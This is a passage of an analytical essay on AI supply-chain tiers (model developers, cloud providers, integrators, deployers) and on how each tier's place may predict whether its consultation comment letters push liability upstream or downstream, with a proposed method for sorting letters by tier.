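# How a company's place in the AI supply chain predicts its stance in public consultations

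## The tiers of the AI supply chain and the consultations that ask about them

In a public consultation, a government or regulator invites written views on a policy before settling it. Consultations on artificial intelligence draw submissions, known as comment letters, from the companies that the rules would bind. Many of these companies write about who should test and document an AI system, and who should pay if it hurts someone. They can disagree about this because several companies are usually involved in one AI product. One trains the underlying model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third builds the model into a product, and a fourth uses the product in its own work. Each of these roles is a tier of the AI supply chain.

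Do companies use their comment letters to move responsibility onto other tiers? And does a company's tier predict whether it pushes responsibility upstream, towards the model's developer, or downstream, towards the model's final use? No published study appears to have sorted comment letters by tier, so answering these questions requires reading the letters themselves.

### One product and four companies

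A hospital might use a tool to draft discharge summaries, the notes it sends to a patient's family doctor after a stay. This example is invented, but the arrangement behind it is ordinary.

The chain begins with a foundation model developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains a general model on which others build. The developer knows what data it used, how the model scored in its tests and where it tends to fail. It can retrain the model, replace it or withdraw it. It sells access directly or through a cloud company, and it generally has no view of the hospital. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the mismatch from both ends: developers know their models' weaknesses but not the uses, while the organisations at the far end know the uses and may never hear of the weaknesses. (Microsoft helped pay for that research, which is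 worth remembering in a field where suppliers have a stake in the answer.)

The next tier is the cloud provider, which rents out computing power and often resells access to other companies' models. It has contracts with both developers and customers. Microsoft explains that when it offers a partner company's model, the partner sets the licence terms and the price, and Microsoft runs the hosting. A cloud provider can filter a model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can also limit what the developer sees. Microsoft states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI or to the other developers whose models it sells directly, though authorised Microsoft employees may read samples that its monitoring system has flagged.

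Which companies see customers' data is a commercial choice, and it can change within months. In June 2026 *Data retention*, a page of documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, described a setting that let Amazon share customers' data with model developers. Customers needed that setting to use certain models. By November AWS stated that it shared no such content with developers. Amazon may instead review prompts and outputs itself for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, because human review is a condition of access to those models, so a developer can set terms for traffic that it never sees.

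The integrator builds someone else's model into a product it sells. Here, the integrator is a medical software company that picks the model, connects it to the hospital's records and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. It knows its product and customers but cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, and unless it is large, it usually accepts the supplier's contract as written. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) attributes this weak position to unequal dependence, since the integrator may need one supplier for a critical function while the supplier has so many customers that it hardly needs any one of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for the data they and their end users put in, and for the content they generate.

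The deployer, at the far end of the chain, is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The hospital knows its patients, and it is the only company in the chain that can find out whether its doctors read the drafts or just sign them. It can require a check, restrict the tool to some wards or stop using it. It normally has a contract only with the integrator. In recruitment, the deployer is an employer that uses software to rank job applicants. Patients and applicants typically have no contract with anyone further up the chain.

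Real supply chains don't divide neatly into tiers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as a network, since a company can be upstream of one organisation and downstream of another. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, sells models and runs a chatbot. The map leaves out private deals because it relies on public documents.

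Researchers also divide the chain differently. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) has a category for fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for a narrower job, but none for cloud providers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists six roles, from infrastructure to consumers. Terminology varies too. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model and "user" for an organisation like the hospital, whereas the EU AI Act calls the hospital the "deployer". Anyone comparing letters has to check which meaning an author had in mind to avoid mistaking which tier a call to regulate deployers is aimed at.

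### Why harm is hard to trace

Suppose the tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and the family doctor prescribes penicillin. The developer may have released an update that made the model's summaries shorter, the integrator's system prompt may have limited them to one page, or the hospital may keep allergies on a scanned form that the software never reads. All three may also have happened together, though each would have been harmless alone, and a tired doctor may have signed the draft.

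To find out, someone would have to see the whole chain, and nobody can. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may not know who is further along the chain. Even if the hospital learned which model the tool runs on, it could still have no access to the training or the test results.

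*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt to a model but can see only the instructions it wrote. Two sets of instructions might conflict without either author knowing.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that has to manage it. The supplier may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know about it. Or the risk may arise only when separately built parts are combined, as with the one-page limit and the scanned form, so that it appears only in use.

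A proper risk assessment requires knowledge of how a system was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company has enough of both, so laws that rely on risk assessment are arguably unsuited to these chains. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often this happens. Companies could share some of the missing information. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, wants regulators to require companies to pass on critical information, with channels through which a hospital, for example, can report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them. Cobbe and colleagues expect less from such measures, because even if suppliers checked their customers' purposes, as banks do, they would see only a step or two further along the chain.

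Different regulators can oversee different parts of an AI supply chain, and each can hold its own consultation about its part. Brown describes a company that sells a British hospital a tool for spotting signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool includes another firm's voice recognition model, which transcribes doctors' comments. The medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection authority may ask for documents about the models, and the care inspectorate looks at the hospital.

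### Duty, liability and two terms from data protection

"Responsibility" covers both duties and liability, which a company may want to treat quite differently. A duty is something a rule requires a company to do in advance, such as testing or documentation. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm after it has happened. Hopkins and colleagues make a similar distinction among responses to harm. Prevention comes before the damage, and reparation compensates for it afterwards. Between the two they place recourse, which halts a harm, and repair, which corrects it.

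Duty and liability can fall on different companies. A law might require the developer to test the model but leave the hospital to compensate the patient, and the hospital might then try to recover the money from the integrator under their contract. The two also affect each other. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute, but depends on what someone could foresee and what precautions they took. A duty to test, or to pass on test results, therefore changes what a company can later claim it did not know. So a developer might support a documentation duty and oppose every form of liability in the same letter, which could not then be classified simply as "for" or "against" responsibility.

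Companies also borrow the distinction between controllers and processors from data protection law. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and carries the main legal responsibility. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. In the discharge example, the hospital would ordinarily be the controller, while the integrator and the cloud provider would present themselves as processors. Microsoft calls itself a processor when it hosts partner companies' models. The role appeals to AI suppliers because the law already places fewer obligations on a business that only follows its customers' instructions.

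However, Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice decides who is a controller by looking at who actually influences the processing, regardless of the contract, and that it has found several controllers in a single chain. In 2023 they considered AI suppliers likely to be controllers if the suppliers used customers' data to improve their own services, regardless of their contract terms. Brown agreed that year that this was possible. Microsoft now says that it does not use prompts and outputs to improve its products without the customer's permission, which somewhat weakens the objection in its case.

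A deeper problem is that the distinction fits AI in general less well than it fits personal data. A processor follows instructions, but a model developer decides much of how the product will behave before any customer uses it.

### How governments ask

Consultations differ first in the stage the policy has reached. In a call for evidence, which American agencies call a request for information, an authority asks open questions, usually before it has a draft. A proposed rule sets out wording that would bind companies, and they can respond with amendments as small as replacing "developer" with "deployer" in one clause. Draft guidance explains how an authority intends to interpret or apply existing rules. The stage limits what a company's response can reveal. If a company doesn't mention liability when it responds to draft guidance on documentation, it has probably just answered the question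 it was asked.

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, opens most of the EU consultations that matter here and posts the replies on its "Have Your Say" website. Its call for evidence on reforming its own lawmaking ran from 7 January to 4 February 2026, and the Commission promised to take the input into account, according to the text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The docket (a consultation together with all the letters it receives) held 288 submissions. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) counts 100 from business associations and only 22 from individual companies. These categories don't distinguish a model developer from a hospital supplier, and an association may have members in every tier.

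The Commission publishes summaries of consultation responses and does not have to reply to each author. For a consultation on product legislation, it planned a factual summary eight weeks after closing and then a report on how the input had shaped the proposal, according to LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*. Public consultations have normally lasted 12 weeks. The reform that the Commission announced in April 2026 allows it to shorten them by up to six weeks, as AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour and a critic of the change, points out. Targeted consultations, which the Commission holds with selected participants, are harder to follow from outside. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, criticises the reform for setting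 no transparency, balance or registration requirements for them.

In the United States, whether an agency must respond to comments depends on the stage of the consultation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish the proposal, accept written comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down. Agencies have no such duty to respond when they issue a request for information. The Act also exempts most guidance, although agencies often invite comments on drafts anyway. Most comments are posted on Regulations.gov or the agency's own site, so American comments are comparatively easy to collect.

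British departments and regulators each open their own consultations, and no general statute governs how they do it. The Cabinet Office asks departments to publish a response within 12 weeks or explain why they have not, and the courts expect an authority that consults to consider the replies conscientiously. Departments often publish only a summary of the replies, so outsiders can frequently read only the letters that companies chose to post themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has a firmer obligation than departments do. When it makes rules after consulting, it must generally publish an account of the comments and its response to them.

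The authority also runs less formal exercises, such as the call for input behind its 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Some British consultations come from bodies that don't make rules. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, consulted on a draft statement of how the existing private law of England and Wales treats liability for AI harms. Companies could argue about who is liable, but the consultation proposed no new duties.

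Singapore has no general counterpart to the American Act. Ministries and regulators decide when to consult, often on guidelines rather than binding rules, and they commonly publish a response that groups the comments by theme. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, normally also publishes the submissions with the respondents' names, but a company can ask it to keep its submission private.

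## Why a company's tier should predict its stance

Responsibility for an AI system costs money, and when one company avoids it, another company in the same chain often has to pay. Each tier therefore has a reason to want a different rule, and we can work out what each should ask for before reading any letters. Making these predictions first is important because anyone who has already read the letters can find a motive for whatever they contain.

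Political scientists have used this approach on a consultation about AI. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) assumed that businesses mainly seek profit and that campaign groups, unions and research institutes mainly have other aims. They therefore predicted that businesses would care more about innovation and less about protection than the other groups, and tested this against 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation. Businesses were less worried about AI and favoured laxer rules, although every group supported some form of regulation. Tallberg and colleagues treat businesses as a single group in this comparison, but acknowledge that leading AI developers may want different rules from other companies.

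### One loss and two companies

In a simple example with invented figures, the supply chain has only a developer and a deployer. If neither takes any care, the expected harm to patients (the cost of the possible injuries multiplied by their likelihood) is 100. The developer can spend 20 on better testing, which removes 60 of that harm. The deployer can spend 10 on a check by doctors, which removes 30. The two precautions catch different errors, so their effects add up.

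Suppose the law makes only the deployer liable. The deployer spends 10 on the doctors' check, because that saves it 30, and pays for the remaining harm of 70, a total of 80. The developer pays for none of the harm, so it has no financial reason to do the testing. If only the developer is liable, it spends 20 on testing and pays for the remaining harm of 40, a total of 60, and the doctors' check doesn't happen. Taking both precautions would be cheapest overall, since they would cost 30 and leave harm of 10, a total of 40. But each company pays nothing when only the other is liable.

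A law could get both companies to take care by splitting the liability. If each pays for half the harm, the developer saves 30 by spending 20 on precautions and the deployer saves 15 by spending 10, so both have a reason to take care. Other splits also work, as long as each company bears more than a third. Or the law could leave liability with one company and require the other to take care.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Total |
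|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| The deployer is liable, and the developer has a duty to take care | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Each is liable for half the harm | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| The developer is liable, and the deployer has a duty to take care | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Only the developer is liable | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The two companies rank these five rules in exactly opposite order, including the middle three, which prevent the same amount of harm at the same total cost. A deployer that can't escape liability still benefits from a duty on the developer, which cuts the deployer's bill from 80 to 20. So a hospital that expects always to be liable to its patients should still write in favour of testing duties for developers.

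Both companies would do even better if the law imposed no duties or liability on either and patients bore the whole 100. The example therefore predicts a dispute between tiers only where companies expect someone in the chain will have to pay. As long as they still hope to stop a rule altogether, they may all send similar letters.

### The least-cost avoider

Companies seldom ask outright for someone else to pay, but they can argue that responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law, and *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives a short version of it. Calabresi and Melamed reason that, to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low, the law should put the cost on the party best placed to weigh a precaution against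 the harm it prevents. For accidents, that suggests the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily correct a wrong choice by paying the real least-cost avoider to act. This reasoning covers only efficiency, and Calabresi and Melamed add that a society may also care about who ends up richer.

In the example, the least-cost avoider is debatable even though every figure is known, because each side can make true points in its favor. The deployer can point out that the developer's testing removes twice as much harm, and that the total cost is lower when only the developer is liable. The developer can reply that the doctors' check costs half as much as testing and removes just as much harm per unit spent.

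Real companies don't have such figures, and they know their own difficulties better than other companies'. Suppose each company knows its own costs but guesses that the other's are half what they really are. The developer then believes the hospital could remove 30 of the harm for 5, and the hospital believes the developer could remove 60 for 10. Each concludes in good faith that the other is the cheaper avoider. A developer that has struggled to stop its model from leaving things out may assume that a doctor can check a draft quickly. The hospital knows how many drafts a doctor signs in a shift, and may assume that the developer could fix the fault with an update.

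The economist Mario Rizzo thought this problem was general. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his argument, changing technology and uncertainty about which harms are foreseeable make the cheaper avoider too hard for courts to identify. Rizzo preferred strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it even after taking reasonable care. That rule would do little to settle who pays in an AI supply chain, where several companies may have caused the harm together.

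Companies can make a similar argument about control. The control principle holds that whoever controls a step in an AI system's life should answer for that step. Teichmann uses it, along with the principles of foreseeability, benefit and capability, to divide duties between tiers. But a company can cite the control principle accurately in its letter and mention only the steps that another tier controls. Readers can therefore tell little from either argument about whether a company is sincere, but they can see much more easily which tier its letter assigns duties to.

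### Could contracts undo the rule?

Some economists would say that the companies are arguing over very little, because they can reassign responsibility among themselves. This objection goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 essay "The Problem of Social Cost", which Krier and Schwab, in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, credit with introducing the world to transaction costs. These are the costs of reaching a deal, including finding out what it is worth. Without them, the parties should reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law first holds responsible.

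In the example, if only the deployer (the hospital) is liable, it faces a bill of 80. It could pay the developer 30 to do the testing, which would cut the hospital's bill to 50 and give the developer a profit of 10. If only the developer is liable, it could pay the hospital 15 for the doctors' check, which would cut the developer's bill from 60 to 45 and give the hospital a profit of 5. Either way, both precautions happen and the total cost is 40.

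But the law still makes a large difference to each company. The deployer pays 50 under one rule and gains 5 under the other. Calabresi and Melamed make the same point about two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. Whichever has to buy what he wants is poorer than if the law had entitled him to it. The companies would be indifferent only if prices also adjusted, so that a liable developer added its expected costs to the price of its model and the deployer ended up paying them. Companies that expected prices to adjust fully would have little reason to hire lawyers to write about liability. Many do, which suggests that they expect to keep some of the benefit of a favourable rule.

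The objection also assumes that there are no transaction costs, and Calabresi and Melamed note that this has to include perfect knowledge and no obstacles to negotiating. Companies in AI supply chains often don't know who is involved beyond their immediate partners, so a hospital may not know which developer to pay for more testing.

Bargaining power is another obstacle. A small integrator that has to accept its supplier's standard contract can't negotiate for better protection, and the contract may push losses onto the integrator whatever the legal default. A powerful supplier can tolerate a rule that makes it liable if its contracts can pass the loss on to customers, so it should mainly oppose rules that contracts can't override. Small customers should want those rules because they can't get the same protection by bargaining.

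A promise to cover someone's losses is worth only what the promisor can pay, so insolvency limits how far a contract can protect a developer. Suppose the expected harm of 100 is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an injury costing 10,000, and an integrator with assets of 500 has promised to reimburse the developer. If the injury happens, the developer recovers at most 500. The integrator also has little reason to be careful. It can't lose more than 500, which at those odds is an expected loss of 5, so it won't spend 10 on a precaution. A developer with small customers therefore has a reason to care where the law puts the loss, even if its contracts are well drafted.

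The people who get hurt are usually outside the negotiations. A patient can't pay a developer for more testing before an accident, and a contract between companies generally can't cancel the patient's legal claim. Calabresi and Melamed describe effects on outsiders as extremely common and hard for markets to handle. If the law makes the hospital liable, the hospital at least has a reason to pay for testing further up the chain. If patients can't recover from anyone, neither company saves money by preventing the harm, so they have no reason to bargain over prevention.

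### A precedent from accounting

Researchers tried to predict what companies would say in consultation letters from the companies' characteristics long before anyone consulted on AI. In the 1970s the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, considered making companies adjust their accounts for inflation. The change would have raised reported profits at some companies and lowered them at others.

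Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, assumed that managers look after their own wealth. Their model combined taxes, regulation, managers' pay plans, bookkeeping costs and "political costs", the taxes and regulation that conspicuous profits can attract. They predicted that large companies would support a standard that makes their profits look smaller, because it would reduce their political costs. All other companies would oppose the standard if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

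They tested the prediction on companies' submissions to the board's discussion memorandum, an early consultation paper, and found results consistent with the theory. *Preferences for Accounting Standards* (McKee, 1982) reports that the sample had only 34 companies and that the full model explained about 36% of the variation in their positions. Company size alone explained 20%.

McKee then tried a modified version of the model on 80 companies that had answered the board's next document, a draft of the standard itself. Of these, 64 opposed the draft and 16 favoured it. He classified each company with a model fitted to the other 79, because testing a model on the companies used to build it overstates its accuracy. The modified model got 31 of the 80 wrong. An expanded version with three more variables got 47 wrong, which is worse than chance. Predicting that every company would oppose the draft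 would have produced only 16 errors. McKee had changed several of the original variables, so this wasn't an exact repeat, but the failure is hard to dismiss. Size was still the most useful variable, but the expanded model explained only about 17% of the variation, half of what it had explained among 30 of the original companies.

Part of the problem may have been how Watts and Zimmerman measured the companies. When McKee used a different method to estimate how the standard would affect profits, the direction of the change reversed for six of those 30 companies. Putting a company in the wrong tier of an AI supply chain could cause a similar problem.

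The wider theory also had a mixed record. Sennetti and Litt (2013), in *Persuasion as a Prelude to Proof*, reviewed nine later studies that Watts and Zimmerman had cited and counted only three with a statistically significant effect of company size. Sennetti and Litt are determined critics, and their count is strict, since one of the other six studies only just missed the usual threshold. The studies also examined which accounting methods companies chose, not what they wrote to a regulator. However, Watts and Zimmerman conceded in 1990 that the political cost result seemed to hold only for the largest companies, and that the oil and gas industry accounted for it.

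McKee also suggested that his results could mean companies respond to a proposal on what they see as its merits, tempered by the practical difficulty of carrying it out. The same could be true of letters about AI. If so, companies in one tier might still agree with each other because they face the same practical difficulty, but differences between individual companies would matter more than the cost example implies.

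### What each tier should ask for

Foundation model developers should try to place responsibility downstream, on those who use their models. In their letters, they should argue that the danger lies mostly in how a model is used, and ask for duties on risky uses and liability for whoever chose the use. They may accept a duty to document their models, since documentation is plainly their job and costs little compared with paying for harm in thousands of customers' products. The prediction fails if developers, taken together, ask to carry as much responsibility as they try to pass on. Developers that release their models for anyone to download should push responsibility downstream even more firmly, because they give up control on release. Teichmann notes that the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for open models for that reason. If these developers take the same position as the rest, control probably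 affects companies' positions less than one would expect from their arguments.

Deployers such as hospitals and banks can be expected to want their suppliers to take on more responsibility. They would ask for test results, documentation and warnings, and for protection if they followed the supplier's instructions and something still went wrong. It would count against this prediction if deployers asked for the law to leave responsibility with the professional user, or if they opposed new duties for developers. They might oppose those duties because they fear that suppliers will raise prices to cover the cost. Hospitals may also want doctors to have the last word on an AI system's output, which under the control principle would shift responsibility towards the hospital.

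Integrators are likely to ask developers to answer for faults in the model, and deployers to answer for misuse and poor oversight. They depend on the developer's documentation for their own compliance, as Teichmann observes, and they can't supervise the deployer's staff. Almost any collection of letters would fit a loose version of this prediction, so a stricter test is whether the same letter makes both demands, and for those reasons. If half of the integrators blame developers and the other half blame deployers, the average will look balanced but the prediction will have failed.

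Cloud providers are likely to present themselves as neutral infrastructure. They can say that they neither designed the model nor chose how it is used, and ask for an exemption or for a limited role like that of a processor in data protection law. This argument is more convincing from a company that only rents out computers than from one that also hosts models and polices their use. The prediction would be wrong if cloud providers volunteered in their letters to screen customers or vet the models they host, or if their letters were indistinguishable from developers' letters. That last comparison is difficult when one company is both a cloud provider and a developer.

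These predictions must also be more accurate than a guess that ignores tiers, a test the accounting model failed. If 80% of all letters, from every tier, pointed downstream, guessing "downstream" each time would be right four times in five. A developer's letter that pointed downstream would then be weak evidence that the developer's tier had anything to do with its stance. Deployers' letters would be a much better test, because the tier prediction and the simple guess differ for them.

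## Collecting the letters and assigning each company to a tier

Testing these predictions requires a collection of letters and a tier for each company that wrote one. Several research teams have collected many responses to AI consultations, and much of their method is worth copying. But they grouped the respondents to answer other questions, and their groups mix companies from different tiers.

### What three studies compared

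Tallberg and colleagues started with 1,216 responses and dropped 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from businesses and business associations. They analyzed answers to a questionnaire instead of letters. Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged each respondent's ratings to measure how strict a law that respondent wanted. Their model predicted a score of 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs.

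They also split the businesses into technology companies, about a quarter of the total, and all the others. The scores were 4.06 and 4.22 respectively, a gap small enough to be chance. Tier could still matter, because the item on liability asked how important clear liability and safety rules were, not who should be liable. A developer and a hospital could both answer 5 even if each wanted the other to pay.

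In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the responses into Big Tech, Small Tech and Civil Society, and to assign each one up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". After discarding 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, they had 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

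They read another selection of 45 submissions closely. Technology companies and their investors mostly wanted light regulation and federal rules that override state laws, while advocacy groups wanted enforceable ways to hold companies to account. IBM and Microsoft, which have long sold software to other businesses, emphasised trust and documentation, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed. Even companies in the same tier could want quite different things. Anthropic and OpenAI both develop foundation models, but Anthropic asked for mandatory testing where there was evidence of critical national security risks.

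The groups themselves are of little use for comparing tiers. The researchers instructed the model to put every company that isn't mainly a technology company into Civil Society, together with all trade associations. Banks are therefore in the same group as universities, campaigners and thousands of private individuals, and deployers disappear from the counts. Big Tech has the opposite problem, because its 16 companies come from all four tiers. Applying the tier definitions to a few of the respondents gives a very different arrangement:

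| Respondent | Group used by Carvão and colleagues | Probable main tier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Big Tech | Foundation model developer |
| Amazon | Big Tech | Cloud provider |
| Salesforce | Big Tech | Integrator |
| Uber | Big Tech | Deployer |
| Workday | Small Tech | Integrator |
| JPMorgan Chase | Civil Society | Deployer |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Civil Society | Depends on its members |

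In a trial, two language models agreed on a respondent's group about 99% of the time. This shows that the categories are easy to apply, but both models could still put a bank in the same unhelpful category. Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase were discussed separately from the advocacy groups in the close reading. This recovered a little of what was lost in the counts, but three companies are far too few to represent deployers.

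*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies the evidence that commenters give to American regulators. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments from 40 AI dockets at ten federal agencies and cut them to 2,664, mainly by removing short ones. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. A few organisations of several types accounted for most self-citation, although the researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often.

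These results weaken the suspicion that companies use written comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They can't show whether banks and model developers cite different evidence, because Tran and colleagues grouped all companies as "business/industry".

Other work on AI policy has the same gap. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a tool for searching responses to the EU's consultation on digital consumer law, which received 4,325 in total. Users can filter the responses by type of respondent, company size or country, but not by place in the supply chain. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed American rules, has seven categories of commenter, with industry as a single category. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, labels witnesses from OpenAI, IBM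 and Microsoft all as "Tech Industry". No published study appears to sort comment letters by tier.

### Choosing consultations

A docket is suitable if the consultation document includes a question or proposal about which organisation should have a duty or pay for harm. Researchers should choose the dockets before reading the letters, so they aren't tempted to pick the ones in which companies blamed each other.

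The dockets should also include proposals aimed at different tiers. Hospitals and developers will each probably complain about rules for their own tier. If every docket concerned developers, they might push responsibility downstream in their letters only because the rules would apply to them. Dockets that drew letters from at least two tiers are the most useful, since those companies were answering the same questions.

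The White House's 2025 request was too broad to meet this standard strictly, but it is still valuable because all four tiers responded. A company that left responsibility out of its letter may have cared more about energy supply or export controls, so for a docket this broad, researchers should report how many letters from each tier mentioned responsibility.

Tran and colleagues kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, because they wanted evidence that the agency had taken the comments seriously. A study of companies' stances doesn't need this condition, because a company's letter shows its position whether or not the agency acts on it. The condition would also exclude many recent consultations.

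### Removing duplicates and very short comments

Tran and colleagues did most of their cleaning with one rule, which removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. That rule is reasonable for counting citations, but a single paragraph is enough for a company to ask a regulator to move a duty from developers to deployers. A limit of perhaps 50 words would remove greetings and one-line opinions but keep such a letter. With any limit, researchers should check by hand that it hasn't removed a company with a clear position.

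Tran and colleagues compared the comments within each docket and treated two as duplicates if their text was more than 90% similar. If five hospitals send the same letter, drafted by their association, counting it five times would make deployers look more united than they are, so only one copy should count. But if a hospital and a developer send the same letter, this is evidence against the tier prediction, and deleting one copy would hide that evidence. The sensible rule is to keep one copy for each tier and record everyone who sent it.

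Attachments can also contain views that a company doesn't hold. A company that attaches a law professor's article on strict liability, for example, hasn't necessarily endorsed every argument in it. Bertaglia and colleagues went through the attachments to 338 submissions by hand and kept 259 documents, leaving out material such as academic papers.

The letter must also represent the company's position. Carvão and colleagues had to relabel a comment from a Microsoft engineer, which the model had classified as Big Tech although the engineer was expressing a personal opinion. Letters from the same company may also appear under different names. Google, for example, may appear as Google LLC, Google Inc. or DeepMind, and Tran and colleagues merged such names under the parent company. A study of tiers should do the same to avoid counting one company as three, but it should also record what each subsidiary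 does, since a subsidiary may belong to a different tier from its parent.

### Assigning a tier without reading the letter

A company's tier should be based on its products and revenue on the date of the letter. Annual reports, price lists, technical documentation and customer contracts are all suitable evidence, but the letter itself is not, because companies describe themselves in ways that suit their argument.

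The person who assigns tiers shouldn't read the letters, and the person who scores the letters shouldn't know the tiers, as far as that is possible when the letterhead names the company. For example, a software company that sells a diagnostic tool built on another firm's model might call itself "merely a deployer" in its letter and ask for stricter duties on developers. If a researcher accepted that description, the letter would fit the prediction that deployers push responsibility upstream. But the match wouldn't be evidence for the prediction, because the company's self-description would have produced both the tier and the stance.

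The closest precedent is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. Language model agents looked for evidence for and against each company holding each of four roles. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided which roles each company held. A company could hold several roles, but one was its primary role.

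Saeri and colleagues' results show why each company needs a primary role. Of the 200 companies, 186 were deployers in some capacity. Only 15 developed general-purpose models, and this was the primary role of just four. A tier that includes 93% of companies can't predict much, so a researcher should call a company a deployer only if it has no higher place in the chain. The definitions would also need changing, because Saeri and colleagues count companies that put AI into products for their customers as deployers, which would put integrators and deployers in the same tier.

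A researcher can assign a company to a tier by asking, in order, whether it trains a general model and offers it for others to build on, whether it rents out computing power or hosts other companies' models, and whether it sells a product built on someone else's model. If all three answers are no but the company uses AI in its own work, it is a deployer. If more than one answer is yes, the researcher needs the rules for companies in more than one tier.

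Industry codes can help to separate banks from software companies, but they are much less help in separating a company that trains a model from one that resells it inside a product. Even a correct code may mislead. For example, the industry classification in Saeri and colleagues puts Amazon under trade, transportation and utilities, although it runs AWS. Codes look quicker to use because official classifications already exist, but assigning them automatically introduces errors. The automated method that Tran and colleagues used was right for only 84% of the 100 organisations checked.

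Some respondents don't fit any of the four tiers. They include chipmakers, venture capital firms and suppliers of training data, a role that Hopkins and colleagues treat as separate. A larger group of companies train their own narrow models and sell the product, such as a tool that only detects tumours. These companies resemble integrators, but they have no foundation model developer to blame. Researchers should count all these respondents separately and leave them out of the main comparison.

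A bank that builds AI tools for its own staff is harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues list JPMorgan Chase among the developers of specialised AI, a role held by 86 of their 200 companies. JPMorgan would still be a deployer here because it sells banking, not AI. But recording that it builds some of its own tools would let researchers check whether such banks write differently from banks that buy all their AI tools.

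Two people should assign the tiers independently and report how often they agree. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, using two language models to classify the organisations involved in AI incidents. It assigned roles from the facts of each incident instead of the labels in existing databases, one of which had listed hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on an AI system's provider but only 0.66 to 0.84 on its deployer. If letters follow the same pattern, tier assignments at the downstream end of the chain will need the most checking.

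### Companies in more than one tier

Microsoft trains models, hosts other developers' models and sells office software with AI built in. A company like this should have a main tier, the one that earns it the most revenue from the kind of AI the docket is about. Using total revenue instead would classify Google as an advertising company, which is accurate but doesn't help to explain a letter about foundation models.

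A company's main tier can vary between dockets. A company that sells both cloud services and medical software might be a cloud provider in a consultation on model hosting and an integrator in one on hospital tools. Published accounts often don't break down revenue finely enough to identify the main tier, and some developers publish no accounts. When the evidence is weak, researchers should record every tier the company occupies and mark the main one as uncertain.

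Some companies fit more than one tier, so researchers can run the comparison three times, first using each company's main tier, then its next most plausible tier, and finally leaving those companies out. If the pattern appears only with the main tiers, the choice of tiers may have created it. Leaving these companies out of all three runs would be a mistake, because they include most of the large cloud providers and some of the most active letter writers.

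### Trade associations

Associations are too important to discard, since they can send far more submissions than individual companies. But they are hard to assign to a tier when their members want each other to be held liable.

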